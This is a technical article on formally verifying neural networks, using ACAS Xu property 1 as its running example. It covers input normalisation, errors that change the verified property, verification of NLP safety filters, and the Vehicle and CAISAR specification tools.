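Two variables in ACAS Xu could have raised this problem: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations instead of encoding the variables as inputs. When the time falls between two of the nine values, as 7 seconds does, a running program needs a rule for choosing a network. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks,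 so if it is proved for each of them, it holds whichever rule is used.

For their 2017 evaluation of Reluplex, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of collision-avoidance networks in feet, radians, seconds and feet per second. The first four properties each apply to at least 36 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. Some properties, such as property 3, are plain safety requirements. Property 1 only limits the clear-of-conflict score, so it is closer to a sanity check.

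The normalisation constants are in the network files. The text format, called .nnet, dates from 2016 and has header lines for the minimum, maximum, mean and range of each input. The mean and range lines end with one extra number each, for the outputs. A published ACAS Xu file has these values:

| Quantity | Minimum | Maximum | Mean $m$ | Range $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 0 | 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 |
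| Angle to intruder (rad) | $-\pi$ | $\pi$ | 0 | $2\pi$ |
| Intruder's relative heading (rad) | $-\pi$ | $\pi$ | 0 | $2\pi$ |
| Own speed (ft/s) | 100 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 0 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| All five scores | – | – | 7.51888402… | 373.94992 |

The file stores $\pi$ and $2\pi$ as decimals. MathWorks lists the same constants for the competition's version of the networks, with the output values rounded to 7.52 and 373.95. A second version of the networks takes feet, radians and feet per second directly and needs no conversion.

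The range listed for distance is 60,261, which is 499 less than the difference between the listed maximum (60,760) and minimum (0). The training data probably started at 499 feet. The lookup table for ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones, starts at exactly that distance. Because the listed range is smaller than the difference, normalised distances run from −0.3284 to 0.6799, a span slightly greater than 1.

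### Property 1 in full

In physical units, property 1 has three input constraints and one output constraint:

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691, \qquad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145, \qquad v_{\text{int}} \le 60, \qquad \text{clear-of-conflict score} \le 1500.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance. Each input constraint has only one end, and the two angles have no constraint at all. The missing bounds come from the table above. Converting the three given bounds yields

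$$\frac{55{,}947.691 - 19{,}791.091}{60{,}261} = \frac{36{,}156.6}{60{,}261} = 0.6,$$

$$\frac{1145 - 650}{1100} = 0.45, \qquad \frac{60 - 600}{1200} = -0.45.$$

All three results are exact. Converting 0.6 back to physical units gives exactly $0.6 \times 60{,}261 + 19{,}791.091 = 55{,}947.691$. The complete box is as follows.

| Input | Physical interval | Normalised interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.6798577687… |
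| Angle to intruder | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ rad | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's relative heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ rad | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |

For the output, $u(y) = 373.94992\,y + 7.51888402\ldots$, which is increasing. A score of at most 1,500 therefore means

$$y_0 \;\le\; \frac{1500 - 7.51888402\ldots}{373.94992} = 3.99112564586\ldots,$$

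where $y_0$ is the network's first output, the one for clear of conflict. In the VNN-LIB language, after the version line, the search for a violation is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.67985776871))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[2] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[2] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[3] 0.45))
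(assert (<= X[3] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[4] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[4] -0.45))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.99112564586))
```

The distance bound and the score threshold are both long decimals, so they had to be rounded. Here the bound is rounded up and the threshold down, so the query still includes every violation.

Both conditions for carrying a proof over now hold, provided $P$ includes the upper limit on distance and the other limits from the file. Without the upper limit, "at least 55,947.691 feet" also covers an intruder at 70,000 feet, a distance that normalises to about 0.833 and lies outside the box. Whether a proof applies to that encounter depends on the surrounding program. The format's documentation describes the minimum and maximum as values for keeping inputs within the expected range. If the program replaces 70,000 with 60,760 before normalising, that replacement is part of $e$, the result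 is on the edge of $Z$, and the proof applies. If it doesn't, the proof covers distances only up to 60,760 feet.

Such clamping also affects counterexamples. One at the far edge of the box would correspond to every distance from 60,760 feet up.

Tools have proved property 1 both in physical units and in normalised inputs. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, gives the property in both forms. On the first network, the verifier nnenum proved the normalised version within the ten-minute limit, but the verifier Marabou timed out. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* uses the networks that take physical units and reports a proof for all 45, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out.

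The MathWorks version needs a different output conversion. Its software selects the output with the highest score, so the example multiplies every output by −1, and "at most 1,500" becomes "at least −1,500". The example then adds a layer with two outputs, one equal to the negated score plus 1,500 and the other always zero. Property 1 holds if the first output is always the larger, so a tool for checking classifications can prove a statement about a threshold. The requirement $Q$ stays the same throughout, while $u$ and $R$ change together.

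Property 2 shows why it helps to convert counterexamples back to physical units. It has the same input box as property 1 and requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory never get the worst score. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. A vector such as (0.65, 0.25, −0.1, 0.48, −0.47) from this box means little to an aviation expert. In physical units, it describes an intruder 58,961 feet away, directly to the left, flying at 36 feet per second while one's own aircraft flies at 1,178, and an expert can judge whether a bad score for clear of conflict matters in such an encounter. The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

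### Where 55,947.691 comes from

A requirement in feet would not normally specify thousandths of a foot, especially for an aircraft more than ten miles away. Katz and colleagues give their distance bound to that precision without explaining it. Somebody seems to have chosen 0.6 as the normalised bound and then converted it to feet. Normalised values with one decimal place are 6,026.1 feet apart, so a distance picked at random to the thousandth of a foot would have about a one in six million chance of matching one. The two speed limits fit the same explanation. They normalise to 0.45 and −0.45, which select the top 5% of one range and the bottom 5% of the other.

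The CAISAR tutorial adds some support, because it adapts its normalised bounds from values in the original authors' repository. Other tool builders therefore did not invent the normalised form later. This does not settle the order, but the digits of 55,947.691 are hard to explain unless the normalised form came first.

The other bounds suggest that the properties have mixed origins:

| Bound | Physical value | Normalised value |
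|---|---|---|
| Property 1, distance | 55,947.691 ft | 0.6 |
| Property 1, own speed | 1,145 ft/s | 0.45 |
| Property 1, intruder speed | 60 ft/s | −0.45 |
| Property 1, score | 1,500 | 3.9911… |
| Property 3, distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.3035… to −0.2986… |
| Property 3, own speed | 980 ft/s | 0.3 |
| Property 3, intruder speed | 960 ft/s | 0.3 |
| Property 4, own speed | 1,000 ft/s | 0.3182… |
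| Property 4, intruder speed | 700 to 800 ft/s | 0.0833… to 0.1667… |

The score threshold in property 1, the distances in property 3 and the speeds in property 4 are round numbers only in physical units. The two speeds in property 3, 980 and 960, both normalise to exactly 0.3. Whoever wrote the properties seems to have chosen some values in physical units and others in normalised units, sometimes within a single property.

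The physical and normalised versions of property 1 are equivalent in real arithmetic, whichever came first, but the order does affect how much meaning to read into the physical figures. They describe one corner of the network's input box, with about 0.02% of its volume. In that corner, one's own aircraft flies at 780 miles per hour or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder flies at no more than 41. "Distant and significantly slower" is a sensible description of this intruder, but a domain expert starting from real encounters would probably have chosen a different set of inputs.

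The origin of the bound would also matter if the developers retrained the networks on new data and the normalisation constants changed. If the mean distance rose by 1,000 feet and the range stayed the same, a query that kept 0.6 would start at 56,947.691 feet and leave out encounters in the 1,000 feet below that, which the stated property covers. To keep the requirement unchanged in feet, the engineer would have to lower the normalised bound to about 0.583.

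## Errors that make the verified property differ from the stated one

Converting property 1 took five pairs of bounds, one threshold and a dozen constants. A mistake in any of them would still have produced a well-formed query, but the verifier would have returned an answer about a different set of encounters. How useful that answer is depends on how the set in the query, $Z$, compares with the correct set, $e(P)$.

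### Too large, too small, displaced or empty

The table assumes that the output condition is correct.

| $Z$ compared with $e(P)$ | A proof covers | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | all of $P$ | may lie outside $P$ |
| Smaller | part of $P$ | is genuine |
| Displaced, with some overlap | the overlap | may lie outside $P$ |
| Displaced, with no overlap | none of $P$ | always lies outside $P$ |
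| Empty | nothing | cannot exist |

An input set that is too large can waste time but can't cause a violation to be missed. For the car's property, the correct bounds are 0.09375 and 0.90625, or 3.25 metres either side of the centre of the road. An engineer who uses 0 and 1 includes readings out to 4 metres. A proof still covers the 3.25 metres, but a counterexample at 0.95 is a reading of 3.6 metres, where the requirement doesn't apply. The old competition rule that Ladner and colleagues describe enlarged $Z$ in the same way by allowing a small tolerance on input constraints.

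An input set that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large. Suppose an earlier version of the car's network took positions from −5 to 5 metres, and the engineer converts the property with those old constants. The bounds become 0.175 and 0.825, which correspond to 2.6 metres either side of the centre in the current network. The proof then omits the outermost 0.65 metres on each side, where the car is closest to leaving the road.

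Forgetting to subtract the mean distance when normalising property 1 displaces the input set. The bounds become 0.9284 and 1.0083 instead of 0.6 and 0.6799, which correspond to distances from 75,739 to 80,551 feet on the network's scale. The stated property covers distances only up to 60,760 feet, so the two sets have no encounters in common.

An empty set usually comes from a conversion that somebody left half finished. If the engineer normalises the upper bound on distance but not the lower one, the query contains these two lines:

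```
(assert (>= X[0] 55947.691))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.68))
```

No number satisfies both constraints, so the query has no solution for any network or output condition. A verifier treats an unsatisfiable query as proof of the property, so a correct one reports that the clear-of-conflict score never exceeds 1,500. If the engineer reverses the output condition, it also reports that the score always exceeds 1,500. Logicians call such proofs vacuous. Swapping a lower and an upper bound also produces vacuous proofs.

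An engineer can test whether the input set is empty by deleting the output condition and rerunning the query. The answer should be "sat", because any permitted input is then a solution. When the input condition contains "or", each branch needs its own test. If one of the two angle intervals in property 6 is empty, the combined test still returns "sat" because of the other, and a proof would cover only intruders on one side of the aircraft.

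Errors that shrink or empty $Z$ do more harm than errors that enlarge it, and are harder to discover. An engineer who receives a counterexample will normally look at it and may notice that it describes an impossible encounter, but a proof gives the engineer no example to check.

### Common causes

Most of these errors come from a few ordinary mistakes. The ACAS Xu example in the documentation of DNNV, a framework that passes a property to different verifiers, shows how they can arise. The user writes the subtraction of the mean and the division by the range into the property, which works if the user has the right constants and knows which form of input the network expects.

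The next table shows how several mistakes change the distance bounds of property 1. The last column gives the resulting query in feet, using the correct conversion for the network in question.

| Conversion | Distance bounds in the query | Distances covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 to 0.6799 | 55,948 to 60,760 ft |
| Normalisation omitted | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 3.37 to 3.66 billion ft |
| Normalisation applied twice | −0.3284129 to −0.3284116 | 0.6 to 0.68 ft |
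| Mean not subtracted | 0.9284 to 1.0083 | 75,739 to 80,551 ft |
| Range taken as maximum minus minimum | 0.5951 to 0.6743 | 55,651 to 60,424 ft |

If normalisation is omitted, the intruder is about 640,000 miles away, more than twice as far as the Moon. Applying normalisation twice puts the intruder, which the property describes as distant, seven or eight inches away and gives it a negative speed, between −0.5 and −0.45 feet per second. This can easily happen by accident if someone runs the normalised query on the version of the networks that takes physical units.

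The error in the last row is more plausible and harder to spot. Someone could calculate the range of distances from the listed minimum and maximum, which gives 60,760 instead of the network's constant, 60,261. The resulting query includes about 300 extra feet at the near end and omits 336 feet at the far end. Using constants from another dataset or an older version of the model causes similar errors, which are also hard to spot because the numbers look right and the queried set mostly overlaps the intended one.

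Putting the features in the wrong order can reverse a property's meaning. Swapping the two normalised speeds in property 1 makes the query describe an aircraft flying at 100 to 155 feet per second and an intruder at 1,140 to 1,200. In the car example, swapping the current and previous sensor readings wouldn't change the input box, because both readings have the same bounds, but it would change the output condition, which counts the current reading twice and subtracts the previous one. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the types in Vehicle's language catch a vector of the wrong length. That check would miss swapped speeds, because swapping them doesn't change the vector's length.

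Clipping can cause errors in either direction. An image program may store intensities between 0 and 1, so a nearly black pixel can't become much darker. A robustness query without this limit includes pixels with negative brightness. A proof still holds for real images, but a counterexample may not be a valid image. Cordeiro and colleagues print two image specifications, one in CAISAR and one in Vehicle, and both include a line that keeps every perturbed pixel between 0 and 1. The usual textbook definition of robustness doesn't include this constraint.

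The opposite mistake is to apply the limits 0 and 1 after standardisation. A standardised value of 0 is an average pixel, and 1 is one standard deviation brighter. With a standard deviation of 0.247, such a query would allow only about a quarter of the brightness range, and none of the darker half.

### Errors in the output condition

Even with a correct $Z$, a proof does not establish the requirement if the output condition is weaker than the requirement. Suppose the engineer converts the inputs of property 1 but leaves the threshold at 1,500. An output of 1,500 from the normalised network corresponds to a score of 560,932, so the query only checks for scores above that. The property could then be proved even if the clear-of-conflict score were hundreds of times higher than the requirement allows. If the engineer instead uses the normalised threshold, 3.99, with a network whose outputs are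 already in score units, the condition is far too strict, and the verifier would report violations at scores that the requirement permits.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the user must also negate the property by hand to write the query. An image classifier with ten classes violates robustness if any of the nine wrong classes beats the right one, so the nine comparisons must be joined with "or". With "and" instead, the verifier searches for an image on which the right class comes last, and failing to find one proves very little. This mistake is hard to spot in review because the full robustness query in their example is a couple of thousand lines long.

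### One pixel radius, three normalised radii

Image classifiers usually standardise red, green and blue separately. For the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, commonly used standard deviations are 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616, on a scale where intensities run from 0 to 1. A typical robustness property allows every intensity to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Subtracting the mean does not affect the size of a change, so only the division matters:

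$$\frac{8/255}{0.2470} \approx 0.127, \qquad \frac{8/255}{0.2435} \approx 0.129, \qquad \frac{8/255}{0.2616} \approx 0.120.$$

The cube in pixel space therefore becomes a box with three different widths. A query that uses one radius for all channels encodes a different property. The next table converts three such radii back to brightness steps.

| Single normalised radius | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
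| Correct for red (0.1270) | 8 | 7.89 | 8.47 |
| Correct for green (0.1288) | 8.12 | 8 | 8.59 |
| Correct for blue (0.1199) | 7.55 | 7.45 | 8 |

These small differences matter because stored intensities are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A radius of 7.89 steps permits a change of 7 but not 8, so a proof that uses red's radius for every channel omits every image in which some green value has changed by the full 8 steps. Using green's radius for every channel is safe because it is the largest. It also covers exactly the right 8-bit images, since 8.59 is less than 9, but it adds fractional intensities that can cause spurious counterexamples.

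Scaling the radius wrongly can change the apparent robustness a lot. If the engineer forgets to divide by the standard deviation, a radius of 8/255 in the normalised space allows the red channel to change by only about 2 steps instead of the intended 8. The network will then seem robust to changes four times as large as those the proof covers. Dividing twice allows a change of about 32 steps, so a network that meets the requirement may fail the query.

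### Inputs that cannot occur

Even a perfectly converted box usually contains vectors that the running system would never receive, because an 8-bit image has only whole-number intensities and a verifier considers every real number in between. The 8-step property allows at most 17 values for each of the 3,072 intensities in a CIFAR-10 image, or up to about $10^{3780}$ images, which is too many to check one by one. The continuous box is a practical replacement, and any proof about it also covers the images.

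A verifier that treats pixel intensities as continuous can return a counterexample that is not an 8-bit image, such as one with an intensity of 100.37. The engineer then has to round it to an 8-bit image and run the network again. If the rounded image gets the right label, the property remains undecided for 8-bit images, because the verifier has refuted only the continuous version and a different 8-bit image might still be a violation.

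Very small radii create the opposite problem. Neighbouring intensities are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A robustness proof with a radius of 0.001 therefore covers just one 8-bit image, the original, and running the network once would have been enough. (Programs that resize images first can produce fractional intensities, in which case the proof covers a little more.)

Combinations of inputs can also be impossible even when each input is possible alone. The car's property allows the previous reading to be −3.25 metres and the current one 3.25. A real car would not normally move 6.5 metres sideways between two readings, although the simplified model used by Daggitt and colleagues puts no limit on its speed. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only inputs that a network can receive in operation, since there is no reason to require particular behaviour on other inputs.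 But for most networks nobody can define that set mathematically, so specifications commonly cover a small region around each training example instead.

### Sentences as vectors

This substitute is much less reliable for text. A language model first converts each sentence to a vector, called its embedding, which a classifier then takes as input. This conversion replaces normalisation, but it has no usable inverse. Most vectors are not the embedding of any sentence, and an engineer can't convert a region of vectors back into a list of sentences to see what it contains.

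Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured the consequences for two safety filters. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. Each filter should recognise a question however the user words it, but the verified property is that every vector in a region receives the same label.

The experiment started with a small cube around the embedding of each relevant training sentence, 3,400 for the robot filter and 989 for the medical one. The verifier ERAN was run on every cube. New versions of the sentences were then generated by changing letters and words and, for medical queries, by having a language model rephrase them. The experiment counted how many of these new versions fell inside any of the cubes. It was repeated with cubes ten times as wide, and with boxes drawn around several rewordings of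 each sentence.

| Region around each sentence | Filter | Regions verified by ERAN | New versions inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | robot | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube, radius 0.005 | medical | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | robot | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | medical | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | robot | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Box around rewordings | medical | 50.09% | 28.74% |

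The smallest cubes gave the best verification results but were almost useless. For the medical filter, they contained only 10 of 11,209 new versions. Reporting only the 97.86% verification result would make the filter look nearly perfect. The wider cubes contained many more sentences, but ERAN could verify hardly any of those cubes.

Boxes around rewordings did better because their shape matches how real sentences vary. The medical boxes held about as many new versions as the wider cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many of them. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the verified share to 61.57% for the medical boxes and 11.69% for the robot boxes. Training the network on difficult points inside such boxes raised the best results to 83.48% for the medical filter and 45.87% for the robot filter, with boxes built from repeated letters.

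A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased version leaves out the question of whether the other party is a machine. If its embedding lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would then refuse some harmless ones. If the region is instead certified as safe, the filter could let through a dangerous sentence that falls inside it.

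To measure this, they built new boxes from a mixture of letter changes, word changes and rephrasings by a language model, and searched the verified ones for sentences from the opposite class. The worst result was for the robot filter, where 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained such sentences. One such sentence was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" They found none for the medical filter.

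The 0.09% probably understates the problem. Marabou had verified only about 22% of the 3,400 boxes, so 3 errors are roughly 0.4% of the verified ones. The search also counted only variants of sentences already labelled as irrelevant. It would have missed a relevant question that changed its meaning when the language model rephrased it, because the box would have grown to include the new version. This seems to have happened often. Two people checked a sample of the rephrased robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer deserved their label and the other put it at 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones.

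In this experiment, the verified boxes of the best robot and medical networks contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the new wordings, close to the shares of boxes verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. Most of the wordings counted may be ones that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, so the figures are weak evidence of how the filters would handle real users' questions.

### Documented cases

Few conversion errors have been documented in published benchmarks or tools. The nearest case is in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which reports runs of ten ACAS Xu properties in both normalised and physical units. For the physical version, CAISAR added the conversion to the network as extra operations. The two versions should give the same answers. They never contradicted each other with the verifiers PyRAT and nnenum, although many of PyRAT's physical-unit runs timed out and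 some of nnenum's crashed.

Marabou's Python interface gave contradictory results for properties 4, 5 and 9, proving them in normalised units but reporting counterexamples in physical units. Alberti and colleagues traced the problem to an inconsistency between Marabou and its Python interface and reported it to the developers. The constants were correct, so the fault was in the tool, not the conversion. The contradiction shows that checking a property in both units can expose an error, provided the same mistake isn't in both versions.

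The small number of reported errors is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the usual checks would miss them. Ladner and colleagues note that the correct answer to a competition query is generally unknown in advance, so the organisers rely on disagreements between tools to find errors. A wrong constant in the query file causes no disagreement because it affects every tool equally.

The query format does little to catch a mismatch in units or scale. Roy and colleagues report that solvers had implemented incompatible variants of VNN-LIB 1.0, which had no formal syntax. Version 2.0 fixes the syntax and adds checks on number types and on the shapes of inputs and outputs, but its grammar has no way to specify units or scale. Queries deliberately do not name a network file, so that engineers can reuse them when a model changes. The normalised and physical-units versions of ACAS Xu both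 take five numbers and return five, so a query written for one can pass these checks when someone runs it on the other.

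## Languages and tools that perform the conversion

People who verify ordinary software leave most of this conversion to a compiler. In a language such as Dafny, they write the requirement beside the code, and the compiler produces low-level formulas for an SMT solver. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural-network verification needs the same support, and that researchers have put most of their effort into faster solvers instead.

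They list five features that the support should have: a language with a precisely defined meaning, a link from physical to normalised properties, a link from the verified network to the running one, proofs that a separate program can check, and a way to train a network towards the property it must later satisfy. None of the eight existing tools they compare has all five, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, has none of them.

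### The two gaps

The embedding gap concerns the code around the network. Daggitt and colleagues define it as the lack of a practical method for proving that a property of the network $f$ implies the intended property of $u(f(e(x)))$. Alberti and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for queries that depend on a transformation that neither the query nor the network file specifies. Writing the transformation down does much to close the gap in Alberti and colleagues' sense, but closing it in Daggitt and colleagues' sense also requires proving that the conversion is correct.

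The implementation gap is the difference between the network that the verifier reads and the program that runs. The verifier normally reads an ONNX file, which may have been translated from another framework. Most publications assume that a proof about the file also holds for the original network. Cordeiro and colleagues question this assumption because the translation is often manual and unverified, ONNX's documentation describes convolution in a single sentence with no formula, and the format doesn't fix the order of additions. They also cite Cidon and colleagues, who found a 6% difference in accuracy for a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. Image processing is part of $e$, so some of that difference may arise before the network receives its input.

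### Writing property 1 in Vehicle

In Vehicle, the user writes the normalisation as a function and states the property in physical units. Vehicle's tutorial works through property 3 of ACAS Xu and leaves property 1 as an exercise. A shortened solution might look like this:

```
@network
acasXu : Tensor Real [5] -> Tensor Real [5]

shift = [19791.091, 0.0, 0.0, 650.0, 600.0]
scale = [60261.0, 6.283185, 6.283185, 1100.0, 1200.0]

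normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i - shift ! i) / scale ! i
score x = 373.94992 * (acasXu (normalise x) ! 0) + 7.518884

@property
property1 : Bool
property1 = forall x .
  withinLimits x and
  x ! 0 >= 55947.691 and x ! 3 >= 1145 and x ! 4 <= 60
    => score x <= 1500
```

The first declaration introduces a network with five inputs and five outputs. The user supplies the network's file on the command line, so the same specification can be used for all 45 networks. The operator `!` looks up an entry of a vector. The definition of `withinLimits`, left out here, would contain the minimum and maximum of each input. An aviation expert can check the last two lines against the requirement without knowing that the network works with normalised numbers.

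The compiler then does what an engineer would otherwise do by hand:

1. It negates the property, so that the task is to find an $x$ that meets all the input conditions and has a score above 1,500.
2. It substitutes the definitions of `normalise` and `score`, and replaces the call to the network with new variables, $z$ for the network's input and $y$ for its output. This adds the equations $z_j = (x_j - m_j)/s_j$.
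3. It solves those equations for the physical variables, which gives $x_j = s_j z_j + m_j$, and puts the result into every other constraint. The distance condition becomes $60{,}261\,z_0 + 19{,}791.091 \ge 55{,}947.691$, or $z_0 \ge 0.6$.
4. No $x$ is left, so it writes out the query in terms of $z$ and $y$.

Some properties need more than one query. The car's condition puts a lower and an upper bound on the same expression, and the condition fails if either bound is broken. Vehicle therefore generates two queries, which Daggitt and colleagues print in full. One searches for $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \le 2.75$ and the other for $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \ge 5.25$. The property holds if both queries are unsatisfiable.

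Vehicle saves the queries in a folder, together with a plan for combining their answers, and runs the verifier on each query. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, Marabou is the only verifier Vehicle can run, although it can also export queries in VNN-LIB. When Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle uses the equations from step 3 to report it in physical units.

The heading in the tutorial's counterexample to property 3 falls just short of the required 3.10 radians, probably because of rounding. Dividing the reported heading, 3.09999732192, by the tutorial's value for $2\pi$, 6.283184, gives exactly 0.49338. The counterexample's distance and angle also have short normalised values, −0.298553 and 0.009064. The true lower bound on the normalised heading is 0.49338043, so some program between Marabou's search and the printed answer seems to have rounded the solution to six decimals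 and moved it just outside the permitted set.

### Removing the physical variables

The elimination in step 3 is necessary because of the query format. An SMT solver would accept $x$ and $z$ side by side, with equations linking them, but a VNN-LIB query may contain only the network's own inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe the algorithm that Vehicle uses. Their opening example asks whether there are positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ for which

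$$f(a_0 + a_1,\; a_0 - a_1) > 0.$$

The network's inputs are $z_0 = a_0 + a_1$ and $z_1 = a_0 - a_1$. Solving for the original variables gives $a_0 = (z_0+z_1)/2$ and $a_1 = (z_0-z_1)/2$, so the conditions in the query are $z_0 + z_1 > 0$, $z_0 - z_1 > 0$ and $f(z_0,z_1) > 0$.

The time for general elimination grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and even a small image has 784. The algorithm avoids most of this work by first trying to solve for a whole vector at once. In a normalisation, the same equation holds for every entry, so one rearrangement is enough. If solving for the whole vector fails, the algorithm splits the vector or array into parts and tries again, down to single numbers if necessary. It also merges repeated calls to the network when it can show that their inputs are equal, because every extra copy of the network can greatly increase the verifier's work.

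Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. Compilation time grew linearly for image-style robustness properties with 100 to 6,000 inputs. When they forced the compiler to treat every entry separately, compilation became impractical even for fairly small networks.

The algorithm has to recover the physical variables from the network's inputs, and the algebra program that solves the equations determines which conversions it can invert. With a linear solver it accepts only linear conversions, and Vehicle's manual requires specifications to be linear. Standardisation and min-max scaling meet this requirement. If property 1 gave the intruder's position as coordinates $(p, q)$, however, the distance input would be $(\sqrt{p^2+q^2} - m_0)/s_0$, which is not linear, and Vehicle would reject the specification. A stronger algebra program could invert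 some non-linear conversions, but the resulting constraints would often be non-linear too, and few verifiers accept those.

A linear conversion can also lose information. Suppose a network receives only the average of two sensor readings, $z = (a+b)/2$, where both readings lie between 0 and 1. The compiler can replace $a$ with $2z - b$, but it then has no equation to solve for $b$, and the algorithm as published stops with an error. Daggitt and colleagues also mention Fourier–Motzkin elimination in the Vehicle paper. This method removes a variable by comparing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. In this example, $b$ has lower bounds 0 and $2z-1$ and upper bounds 1 and $2z$. A suitable $b$ exists exactly when $0 \le z \le 1$, so the query can use that condition.

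Properties that mix "for every" with "there exists" fail for a different reason. A user might reasonably ask whether, for every intruder position, there is some speed at which the network advises clear of conflict, but verifiers can only search for a single input that satisfies a list of constraints.

In all these cases the user gets an error message rather than a wrong query. Vehicle also tries to locate the cause by rechecking the specification under typing rules that track which expressions are linear. This is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

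### The car that stays on the road

The car example goes further than ACAS Xu because it ends with a theorem about the whole system, namely that the car never leaves the road. The road is 6 metres wide, the crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The controller is a three-layer network that takes the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in sideways velocity.

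Daggitt and colleagues prove this in Agda by induction over time, assuming the controller condition that Vehicle later sends to Marabou. The argument is short enough to reproduce. Let $p_t$ be the car's position at step $t$, $n_t$ the sensor error, $d_t$ the change in wind and $c_t$ the controller's output. In their model, the position changes at each step by the velocity plus the wind speed, so

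$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + c_t + d_{t+1}.$$

The sensor readings are $p_t + n_t$ and $p_{t-1} + n_{t-1}$. The controller condition requires $c_t$, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, to equal some $r_t$ with $|r_t| < 1.25$. Solving for $c_t$ and substituting cancels both positions:

$$p_{t+1} = r_t - 2n_t + n_{t-1} + d_{t+1}.$$

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than $1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3$, so the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre, which is the range that the controller condition covers, so the same argument applies to the next step. The condition's limit of 1.25 is what remains of the 3 metres after allowing for wind and sensor error.

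The theorem covers any number of time steps. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a set of lecture slides (Daggitt, 2026), presents this as the main advantage over tools that simulate all possible behaviours of a system, which can cover only a fixed number of steps. The drawback is that somebody has to find a suitable controller condition. This was easy for the car, but Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario and point out that a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and follow a route.

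Vehicle links the two proofs by exporting the specification to Agda. The network would be too large to write out in Agda, since the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. The exported file therefore declares the controller as an unknown function and takes the verified property from Vehicle's saved results. Agda may recheck a file several times a minute, so Vehicle compares a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the network file with the one it stored during verification, rather than rerunning Marabou each time. If somebody has retrained the network, the Agda proof fails. By June 2026, according to Daggitt's slides, Vehicle could also export to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra.

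### Moving the conversion into the network

CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA List, is like Vehicle in that users write the normalisation as a function and the property in physical units. Its language is derived from the program-verification platform Why3. CAISAR builds a new network to suit the query, whereas Vehicle rewrites the query.

For property 1, the generated network separates the five physical measurements, subtracts each one's mean and divides by its range. It joins the results into a vector, passes the vector to the original ACAS Xu network, then multiplies and shifts that network's clear-of-conflict output to obtain a score. The query can therefore use the distance of 55,947.691 feet and the score of 1,500 directly. The same technique can combine several networks into one, so a property about two networks can be sent to a verifier that accepts only one.

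The verifiers that CAISAR supports, among them α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou, handle the extra operations unevenly. Alberti and colleagues give these times for property 1 on one network:

| Verifier | Normalised query | Query in physical units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 4 s | 4 s |
| PyRAT | 8 s | 11 s |
| Marabou, through its Python interface | 5 s | no answer after 243 s |

Within the time limit, PyRAT settled six of the ten properties in normalised units but only two in physical units. The standalone version of Marabou could not run the generated networks because it doesn't support the operation that joins the five numbers into a vector. Part of the slowdown occurs because CAISAR splits the input into single numbers, while verifiers work fastest on whole vectors and matrices. An ordinary normalisation layer that works on the whole vector would avoid that part of the slowdown.

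A network file can contain non-linear conversions, such as a logarithm or a square root, if the verifier supports them. But CAISAR allows only linear arithmetic, to suit the verifiers, so it too cannot handle the version of property 1 that gives the intruder's position as $(p, q)$.

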